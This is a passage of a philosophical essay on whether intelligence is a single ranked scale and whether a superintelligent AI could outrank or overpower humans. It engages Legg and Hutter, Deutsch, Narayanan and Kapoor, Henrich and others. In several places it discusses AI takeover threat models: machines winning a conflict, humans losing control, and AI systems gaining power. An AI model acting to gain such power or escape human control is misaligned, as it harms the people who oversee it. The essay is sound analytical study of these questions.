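Schneider therefore warns against waiting for a human-like machine as a sign that superintelligence is near. AI could go from narrow tools to superintelligence without passing through the roughly human-like stage that many people expect. Someone who believes in a single scale can accept this, because a machine could match a human's total with a very different mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the scale has a well-defined top or three-quarter mark.

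Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such minds "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar kind that works as ours does. One of their cases is the adversarial example, a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make an image-recognition program label it absurdly. They cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see, though critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions lead humans into ridiculous mistakes too, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. One silly error therefore doesn't establish which step of the staircase a machine belongs on, and neither does a high IQ score.

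Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that the less a mind resembles ours, the more easily we miss what it is up to. Even the goals of an octopus are hard for us to make out. On the staircase, we fail to understand a mind because it ranks above us, but resemblance has nothing to do with rank. A machine might therefore baffle us without being better than us at most things, and we might baffle it too.

### A formula that ranks everything

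Computer scientists have tried to build the very thing that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary. The best-known attempt is the one by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from nearly the same informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

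Here π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a total that never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected success in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

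Each additional bit of program length halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Perfect play in the second environment adds about as much to the score as collecting a thousandth of the reward in the first.

Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but an IQ test would count 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for the same preference for simple explanations.

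Some of the resulting ranks look sensible. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, ranks highest, though no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter are much less sure where people rank. A human should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

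*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises giving simpler environments more weight. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A mind that surpassed us only in very complicated situations would therefore score barely higher than we do. This is a problem for the staircase, because its upper steps are for minds that can do what is too complicated for us.

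A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *K* is therefore relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes each length by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians usually treat this difference as harmless, but the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

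Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. Suppose an environment gives the maximum reward for ever if the agent's first action is "left", and nothing for ever if it is "right". If we choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total, every agent that starts with "left" scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with "right" scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, gets very nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. They also prove that AIXI, the supposedly optimal agent, scores close to the bottom on some machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has a related result, that a suitable reference machine can make an agent's score depend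 almost entirely on any one environment we choose.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by asking which machines other machines can imitate most easily, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

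Legg and Hutter's formula ranks all agents only after someone has chosen a reference machine, which amounts to choosing the weights. This partly supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who claim that equally *plausible* weights give very different rankings. But the proofs show only that absurd weights, such as those from a machine that rewards doing nothing, give absurd rankings. For some pairs of minds, plausible weights may well give the same ranking.

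### How much pluralists have to deny

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum from intelligence realism to intelligence pluralism. Realists believe that there is one universal process of intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims. When larger AI models improve at many tasks together, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see success at whatever the tests contain. Most researchers never say which view they hold. A researcher can also mix the two, for instance by believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because no universal test exists yet.

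Realists and strict pluralists disagree about how to describe a desert ant's navigation. The ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has walked, which works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are the better guide. A realist says that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, but in different ways. A strict pluralist says that human observers impose the description "planning a path", and that ants and people don't share a problem at all. But how the problem looks to the ant may not matter for a comparison, because we can put an ant and a person a hundred metres from home and see which gets back.

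Strict pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If we may judge each mind only by how it copes in its own surroundings, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists could compare other properties, such as efficiency, innovativeness and danger to other agents. The last of these is what people who use the staircase to talk about superintelligence originally wanted to know about.

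Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, dispute the idea that a mind has an intelligence of its own. They attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, including its tools and culture. For example, Fred is a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, while George, in the year 3000, presses a few buttons in an automated factory and makes far better tools with far less effort. Whether Fred or George is better at making tools depends on what each has around him. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no common measure applies across agents and contexts.

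Barack and Jaegle do allow narrower comparisons. We can say that one agent, in its context, does better than another at a given task, or better on average over a stated list of tasks, as long as we acknowledge that we chose the list and the averaging. The overall score on an AI test suite measures success on that suite. Suppose one mind scores 1.0 and 0 on two tests and another scores 0.5 on both. Weighting the tests equally makes the two minds equally intelligent, but Barack and Jaegle think this result comes from the weights, not the minds. But if a third mind scored 1.0 on both tests, it would do at least as well as the others on each, so no weighting would rank it below them.

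Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly allow that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible measures can give the same answer about narrowness, they may also do so for some comparisons of intelligence. Dropping the single ranking would then leave a partial order, in which some pairs of minds, perhaps a human and a flatworm, can be ranked and others, perhaps a mouse and an octopus, cannot.

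### Better at everything, or at enough

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to skill at baseball. A centre fielder needs several separate skills: running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every professional centre fielder is still far better at the position than the post's author, because the professionals are better at all of these skills. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless therefore doesn't follow from his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A reader objected in the comments that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, while nobody has such a list for intelligence.

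The objection is fair, and Leike and Hutter's work makes it precise. Across all the environments that a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads to a situation where they first act differently, then forever rewards any agent that does what the first agent would do there. The first agent does better in that environment, however stupid it is elsewhere. Dominance in every ability therefore makes sense only relative to a limited list of abilities. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is limited to "domains of interest", but it doesn't specify whose interest determines them.

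Suppose we compare two minds on ten abilities, and a lead in one ability doesn't make a lead in another more or less likely. If we pick both minds at random from the same population, the chance that the first dominates the second, beating it at all ten, is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Correlation between the abilities raises the chance that the first mind leads in all ten. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11. The first mind's lead in each ability then behaves like a random number for that ability minus a random number shared by all ten. All the leads are positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest. With perfect correlation the chance is 1 in 2, because whichever mind leads in one ability leads in all of them. So whether minds have ranks depends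 largely on how strongly their abilities are correlated.

A machine built to outdo people could have far better odds than a random draw, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel still think it unlikely that any machine will surpass us at virtually everything. AI systems have a very different architecture from ours, and limits on data and training make them unlikely to reproduce every human capacity. As long as the architectures differ, humans should keep some strengths. Kelly reaches the same conclusion from engineering, where no design can be the best at everything at once. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

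A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different profile, but it doesn't show that the machine will stay worse than us at its weakest abilities. In the table above, C is more uneven than B and still beats it at both abilities. Chess programs work very differently from a grandmaster's brain, but grandmasters have no edge over them. Kelly's trade-off is real, but it mainly limits how well a generalist can do against a specialist with the same resources. A machine with far more resources than a brain might lose to a specialised machine at every task and still beat us at all of them.

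If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that some human strengths will last, no machine will be better than us at everything, but Bostrom's definition requires only "virtually all". Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of surpassing us at each ability, independently of the others. With ten abilities, the chance that it surpasses us at all of them is about 90%. With a thousand, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Yet we would still expect it to surpass us at 990 of the thousand, and we would have little reason to take comfort in the other ten without knowing what they were.

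A lead in a few abilities may be enough to win a conflict, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, and Kelly's own comparison with physical machines supports them. No machine has ever matched a horse at everything, since none can live on grass or give birth to a foal, but tractors and lorries replaced horses because they were better at the work people wanted done. When minds compete for something in particular, the contest determines which abilities count and how much. If a conflict between A and B depended mostly on the first ability, A would win, even though other weights are just as reasonable in the abstract. But people may not find out which weights apply until the conflict is under way.

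## The case that nothing explicable is closed to humans

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, no machine could have thoughts that humans could never follow, a possibility that remains open even if minds have no single order. This thesis, universality, keeps only one step of the staircase, which humans took when they became able to create explanations and chimpanzees never took. On this view, there is no higher step of that kind, so a mind with more speed and memory than ours would differ from us only in degree.

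### One threshold

*Book Review*, a LessWrong summary of the book, says Deutsch calls an explanation good if it accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld. That explanation is easy to vary, since a different goddess with a different reason to leave would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but anyone who changes that explanation gets the seasons wrong.

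People arrive at good explanations by guessing, criticising their guesses and guessing again. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) infers from Karl Popper's philosophy that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create understanding in fundamentally this way. Apes don't create understanding this way. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch cites research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for.

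Deutsch's book compares the threshold to a change in how people wrote numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow. With ten digits whose values depend on their position, people can write any whole number. Another notation might be shorter or easier to use, but it couldn't express a whole number that the digits can't.

Deutsch's main argument is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the reply at length. Deutsch argues that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could provide, then in his view Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal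 to the supernatural.

The second half of this reply is weak, because something that only superhumans could explain would still have an explanation. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it. Deutsch has a fair point about method, though, since we could say "only a higher mind could understand this" about anything we have failed to explain so far, and then stop looking. This risk is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but it isn't evidence that we can solve it.

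The first half depends on a result from computer science. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked Deutsch why an alien's knowledge couldn't be as far beyond us as quantum computing is beyond a chicken. Deutsch answered that there is basically one way to process information. Given the right program and enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer, including, in his view, a brain, can do whatever any other can. So a chicken must lack either memory or the right knowledge, such as how to learn a language. Deutsch thinks the threshold depends mostly on a brain's knowledge rather than its size. He suspects that a chimpanzee's brain is big enough, and that surgery fine enough to implant the right ideas would make the chimpanzee a person.

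### Carrying out a computation and understanding it

Universality is easily confused with a weaker argument. The weaker argument is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program one step at a time. A superintelligent machine would run a program, so a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking, and nothing it thought would be closed to us.

The last sentence doesn't follow, because a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. Suppose a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move. Someone doing one step per second by hand, without sleeping, would finish in nearly 32 years and have an excellent move, but wouldn't know why it was excellent. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion make the same point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book,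 without understanding Chinese.

Deutsch's 2019 essay comes close to equating computing with understanding, which his book doesn't do. Responding to the worry that humans would be to machines as insects are to humans, Deutsch argues that any universal computer can emulate any other, and "hence" human brains can think anything that a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. But the person with the chess program emulates it perfectly and still lacks its grasp of the position, if it has one.

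By the same reasoning, ants could understand everything too, since an ant's nervous system might also be able to carry out any computation if someone could wire it suitably and attach enough memory. Defenders of universality answer that nobody can teach an ant to do this, whereas people can learn to follow any program and invented programming. This is a good answer, but it means the thesis needs evidence about what minds can learn to understand, which has to come from observation. Turing's mathematics covers only what a machine can compute, and no theorem guarantees that a mind able to learn programming can learn everything else.

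### Problems and mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. What is closed to one type of mind may be open to another, as electrons are closed to dogs but open to us. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, that this explanation is no more miraculous than any other in science, and that human minds are closed to it. Deutsch dismisses this possibility as supernatural.

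One of McGinn's two kinds of evidence is the long record of failure. Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes the opening of his paper, where he concludes from this record that "the time has come to admit candidly that we cannot resolve the mystery". The record is weak evidence by itself, because people had always wondered what makes the sun shine, and then physicists worked it out within a few decades of discovering radioactivity.

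His other evidence concerns how we form concepts. We know consciousness by introspection, which shows us nothing of the brain, and we know the brain by observation, which shows us only things in space, such as cells and electric currents. McGinn argues that we can infer only more things of the same kind from those observations, so neither introspection nor observation leads to the property that connects consciousness to the brain. This is a better argument because he identifies what would stop us from finding that property. But physicists have explained their observations with fields and curved spacetime, which are hardly the same kind of thing as what they observed, so McGinn has to show that consciousness is different.

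The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a more general distinction between problems, which we can approach with concepts we more or less understand, and mysteries, which are as obscure today as when people first asked about them. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) begins with Descartes's observation that ordinary speech is endlessly new and suits the circumstances without being caused by them. This may point to a mystery. Linguists can describe the grammar of a sentence, but nobody can say much about why a speaker chose that sentence.

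Chomsky argues from biology. Children learn a language quickly from patchy examples, which suggests that their brains are prepared for languages of a certain kind. But whatever prepares a brain for one kind of thing makes it worse at others. He suspects that science works similarly. Any set of data fits countless theories, yet scientists tend to settle on the same few. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) notes that he sees this convergence as a key sign of an inborn capacity for forming theories. Such a capacity would have limits, just as a rat's cognitive capacities do.

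But scientists might also converge on a theory because experiments eliminate its rivals, or because they learned from the same textbooks. Unlike a child's language learning, science takes generations and uses writing and instruments. Chomsky's remaining argument is that every other animal has limits to what it can understand, and humans are animals. Deutsch needs a reason to treat humans as an exception, and he offers the threshold as that reason.

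Deutsch's best evidence is what humans have already understood. Physicists understand neutrinos and quasars fairly well, although our senses can't detect either and nothing in our evolution prepared us for them. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a page of extracts from the book, includes the argument he is answering, that we shouldn't expect our brains to understand things our senses can't detect. The physicists' success counts in favour of universality, but the sample is biased because it leaves out any strange things that nobody has been able to think of.

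A mind that could understand something closed to humans would not necessarily be on a higher step. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summarizes McGinn's view as being that we are either not smart enough to explain consciousness or "smart in the wrong way". If we are smart in the wrong way, a machine that was worse than us at most things might still find the explanation but be unable to convey it to us.

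### A trillion words

Even if Deutsch is right that nothing explicable is closed to us, his claim has two caveats, time and memory, and it matters how much of each an explanation takes. Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* records the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that a universal machine could do everything a person does, but only with an arbitrary amount of time and computing power. Deutsch agreed, and added that it would mainly lack the knowledge to write the program.

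Someone reading 250 words a minute, without pausing to eat or sleep, would take about 7,600 years to finish a trillion-word explanation, even if every sentence in it were perfectly clear. In principle, nothing in the explanation is closed to this reader, but in practice a human lifetime is only long enough to read the first few billion words.

Deutsch could reply that no good explanation would be that long. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he points out that nobody could memorise all the observations of the planets, yet many astronomers understand the planets' motions as well as anyone, because one theory covers them all. A theory that shortened the trillion words to a million would take 67 hours to read.

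But not everything can be shortened. There are 2^*n* possible texts of *n* bits, and fewer than 2^(*n*−19) strings that are at least 20 bits shorter. So any system of abbreviation can shorten fewer than one in 500,000 of these texts by at least 20 bits (less than three typed characters). Almost all of these texts are gibberish, and the world has turned out to be far more orderly than gibberish. Still, nothing guarantees that every part of it has a short theory. Deutsch might say that a trillion words with no shorter version are a list of facts, not an explanation. This would protect universality, but partly by definition, because anything too long for us would no longer count as explicable.

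A good notation shortens explanations too. James Clerk Maxwell first wrote his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside later used vectors to reduce them to four. People also group details into larger units. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay that also treats general intelligence as all or nothing, gives the examples of grouping a series of chess moves into a strategy and a mass of traders into a market. Each new unit takes up one place in working memory, however much it contains.

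Readers could also share the work. If 7,600 people each read a different part, they would finish in a year. If each then wrote a 1,000-word summary, one person could read all the summaries in three weeks. Much of science works like this, and this approach works well when the parts depend on one another in only a few ways. If the details of each part mattered to every other part, readers would have to compare almost 29 million pairs of parts, and the summaries would omit the details they needed to do so.

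In Deutsch's terms, a mind that can hold many more steps at once differs from a human mind only in degree, since a person could get the same answer with enough time. But that can take so long that, for anyone who has to work alongside such a mind, the difference might as well be one of kind. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps. A person with a notebook can check them one by one and end up certain that the conclusion is true. To find out whether the proof would still work without some two of its steps, she would have to try 499,500 pairs. Rechecking the proof for each pair, at a minute a step, would take her about 950 years. A mind that could survey the whole proof might see at a glance which two steps could be removed.

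In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that understanding takes more than time. He says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate logical symbols, but the child would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out a rule again if he forgot it. The example doesn't settle much, because the child grew up and did understand. He needed more knowledge and perhaps a more mature brain, and it is hard to tell which made the difference.

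Deutsch also argues that we could improve our brains. He told Harris that if an alien's knowledge took up a terabyte and our brains could hold only 100 gigabytes, we could add memory with implants. But he also thinks that surgery could turn a chimpanzee into a person, and nobody concludes from this that chimpanzees can understand skyscrapers. By the same reasoning, implants shouldn't count in our favour, at least until we have them. Deutsch can reply that humans may work out how to improve their own brains, while a chimpanzee would need us to do it. That is a real difference, but it makes universality a claim about what humans could become, whereas Urban claimed that a superintelligent machine couldn't explain itself to us as we are.

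### Twenty thousand years in a week

If Deutsch is right, there can be no quality superintelligence in the strong sense of a mind whose thoughts we couldn't match even with far more time. He concludes that intelligent machines would be people, and no more dangerous than other people. Harris objected that speed alone could make them more dangerous. Machines no cleverer than we are, but a million times faster, would do about 20,000 years of human thinking in a week.

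Deutsch replied that the machines would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and that at that point we could still learn from them or argue with them. But at their speed, that year would be over in 32 seconds. Deutsch answered that slower machines would come first, and that the technology behind them would also speed up human brains. That might happen, but it is a forecast about engineering. Harris asked what would happen if superhuman machines were easier to build than brain implants. Deutsch thought this was a bit implausible, but he didn't claim that universality rules it out.

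Deutsch also agreed with Harris that no deep principle prevents people from building a disastrous machine. He presents universality as something that must be true, but his optimism about machines is only about what we can achieve "if we play our cards right". Even if everything in *The Beginning of Infinity* is correct, people could still lose control of a machine whose plan they would have fully understood after three centuries of study.

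Someone who accepts a single threshold can still end up more worried than Urban. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that developers may give a machine far more computing power than general intelligence requires before it becomes generally intelligent. Once it crossed the threshold, it would be far ahead of humans almost immediately. Deutsch and Pinker doubt that a machine could pull that far ahead so quickly, because new knowledge requires experiments, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

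## The case that power comes from more than intelligence

The slowness of experiments is one example of a broader objection to the staircase. Several critics think that what a mind can do depends on its tools, the knowledge it inherits and what others let it do. Someone who holds this view can accept that minds smarter than ours are possible and still deny that they would dominate us.

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control.

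### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor redraw a picture much like Urban's, with species along a spectrum of intelligence, and reject it. They agree with the pluralists that nobody can measure different species on one scale, but their main objection is that intelligence is the wrong thing to look at. They replace it with capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They don't define capability, but they use the word for what a system can do when given a task. An imprisoned surgeon, for example, has almost no power even though she is as capable as before.

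Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the fear of superintelligence as the belief that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing AI systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that an extremely powerful system has the same goals as people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

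They think human history shows that power can grow without a matching growth in intelligence. People today are biologically similar to their ancestors before technology, yet they can change the planet's climate. To those ancestors we would be "superintelligent" because of our knowledge and tools. Narayanan (2026) adds in a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that learning and tools, not biology, limit how well people do at the vast majority of tasks.

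This comparison shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but it can't show that brains contribute nothing, because everyone in it has a human brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried the opposite comparison by taking a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raising her for nine months like their infant son, Donald. Gua learned to use a spoon and to obey spoken requests, but she never spoke. So access to human tools and teaching is not enough without a brain that can make use of them. A defender of the staircase will add that inventing the tools took intelligence.

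Because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who work with it. Any improvement in the machine also improves the team of person and machine. But this is partly true by construction, because a team can always match its best member by copying that member's answers, even if the other members add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has happened in chess, where a person with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. A person who approves every move because she can't improve on any of them has only nominal control.

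So a lot depends on how many tasks resemble chess. In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. Chess players lack computing speed, which machines can supply. Medical researchers lack knowledge that someone still has to discover. He thinks the limit in writing is intrinsic to the task. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

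Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected that evolution on the savanna never selected anyone for forecasting, so it would be odd if humans had reached the maximum possible skill at it. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and reply that they meant trained teams with polls, data and simple software, not the unaided brain. They think such teams already extract nearly all the useful information from the evidence. The clarification is fair, and it also turns the thesis into separate predictions about particular tasks, some of which could be right and others wrong.

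*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison of AI with earlier technology. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains. If machines also replace brains, it isn't clear what people would move to. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what they want from AI systems and supervise them, much as factory workers now supervise machines. That work also needs brains, so their answer holds only if people remain good enough at it.

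### Explorers who starved

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brains are especially good at learning from other people, which lets know-how accumulate over generations until it far exceeds anything one person could invent. He credits our success as a species to what he calls the collective brain of a human group.

Some of his evidence comes from explorers who had to rely on their wits. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped British ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died. The Netsilik Inuit lived on the same island with far less equipment. They knew how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, make a harpoon from bone and antler, and melt drinking water over a lamp that burned seal fat. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Inuit, and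 came home.

In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and lived on nardoo, a fern the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safe, but the explorers copied only some of the steps, and Burke and Wills wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

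These cases have other possible explanations. Franklin's men were ill, and an island that fed small bands of hunters might not have fed a hundred sailors. A third case separates intelligence from know-how more clearly. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, fish spears and bows. The survivors and their children went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and taught them the skills again. Nothing suggests they had become less intelligent.

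Henrich also has a small model of how this works. He imagines a population of Geniuses, each with a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and a population of Butterflies, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A Genius has only one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. A friend who has the invention manages to pass it on half the time. Let *i* be the chance of inventing it alone, *n* the number of friends and *p* the share of people who end up with the invention. In the long run,

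*p* = *i* + (1 − *i*) × (1 − (1 − *p*/2)^*n*).

The last bracket is the chance of learning the invention from at least one friend. For the Geniuses, *p* comes to 18%, and for the Butterflies to 99.9%. Having ten times as many friends more than makes up for the Butterflies being a hundredth as inventive. This result depends on the invention being fairly easy. If a Butterfly's chance of inventing it were one in a million, a village of 1,000 would wait a thousand generations, on average, before anyone did.

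If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee analogy compares the wrong things. Most of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees would come from our species accumulating knowledge while theirs barely does, and much less from differences between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees with quantities, space and causes, but were far better at learning from others. The children's brains still had years to grow, so the result doesn't show that adults would also be level with chimpanzees on those tasks. Henrich's account supports Vinding's claim that no machine can repeat the step our ancestors took.

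But a machine would have much of our culture too. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with far more of human culture than any person can absorb. They still miss some of it because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit and nobody has written it down. Similarly, Burke and Wills saw people eat nardoo but missed essential steps in preparing it.

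AI systems may also be better than we are at passing on what they learn. If they could pool their memories, as Bostrom suggests, they would match the Geniuses in Henrich's model, but with thousands of friends and no failed lessons. Henrich's account therefore weakens the argument from individual brains but gives a different reason for concern. If human power comes from collective learning, the risk to watch for is a population of machines that collectively learns faster than we do, even if no single machine is much cleverer than a person.

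### Waiting for results

Kevin Kelly, who also rejects the idea of a single scale, coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argues that no mind could work out how the body ages by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because some of the facts it needs aren't in the papers. Somebody has to find them by experiment, and experiments on living cells can go only as fast as the cells do.

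Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to society. They think societies neither will nor should let anyone test drugs or economic policies at great speed, because those tests are experiments on people. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and learning, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads.

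Suppose a project takes people ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experimental results. A mind that thinks a million times faster would still need just over six years if it ran the same experiments, though it might need fewer experiments if it planned better.

Suppose one of 1,000 batches of a chemical is contaminated, and a test can detect even a trace of the contaminant but takes a month. Someone who tests the batches one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. Someone who mixes samples from half the batches, tests the mixture and then repeats this with whichever half is contaminated will need ten months. A third person numbers the batches in ten-digit binary and tests ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains a sample of every batch whose first digit is 1, the second a sample of every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. After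 one month, each result gives one digit of the contaminated batch's number.

Good planning has cut the time from 42 years to a month, but nobody can go lower with this test. Kelly is right that there is a minimum time, though people may be working far above it, as his critics say. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, illustrates both points. It produces in minutes what used to take months in a laboratory, but it could learn to do so only from the roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had spent decades determining.

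People are probably further above the floor in some fields than in others. For AI research, *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the blog Second Thoughts, leaves open whether a superintelligent researcher would be three times as productive as a human or a thousand times. The figure would be closer to three if progress mostly requires many routine experiments on scarce hardware, and closer to a thousand if human researchers regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already had.

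### Planning far ahead

A machine that wanted to take power would presumably need a long-term plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps least with long-term planning, because the further ahead one plans, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can predict. They therefore expect AI to be much better than people at short-term tasks, but to gain little from pursuing long-term goals of its own.

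Weather forecasts show how quickly the returns can diminish. Suppose a small error in a forecast doubles every two days. If a forecaster's measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the error takes about ten more doublings to grow to the same size, so she can forecast about twenty days further ahead. Another twenty days would take another thousandfold improvement, and forecasting a year further ahead would take measurements about 10^55 times as accurate as the original ones. Narayanan uses the same example, and thinks a surprising number of tasks have limits of this kind and that people are already close to them.

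Barak and Edelman also point to political leaders and chief executives, who are usually cleverer than average but seldom the cleverest people. Renée Adams and colleagues measured this in Sweden, where men took an intelligence test before military service. The median chief executive of a large company had scored better than about 83% of the population, but thousands of Swedes with higher scores did not run large companies. This evidence is limited because it covers only differences among humans, and because many very clever people don't want to run a company.

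A long-term plan also probably doesn't need long-term prediction. A chess program in the opening searches some moves ahead, picks the move that leads to the best position and searches again after its opponent has moved, though it can't foresee the end of the game. Small advantages can add up. Someone who starts level with a rival and increases their resources by 1% more every week will have about 177 times as much after ten years, without planning more than a week ahead.

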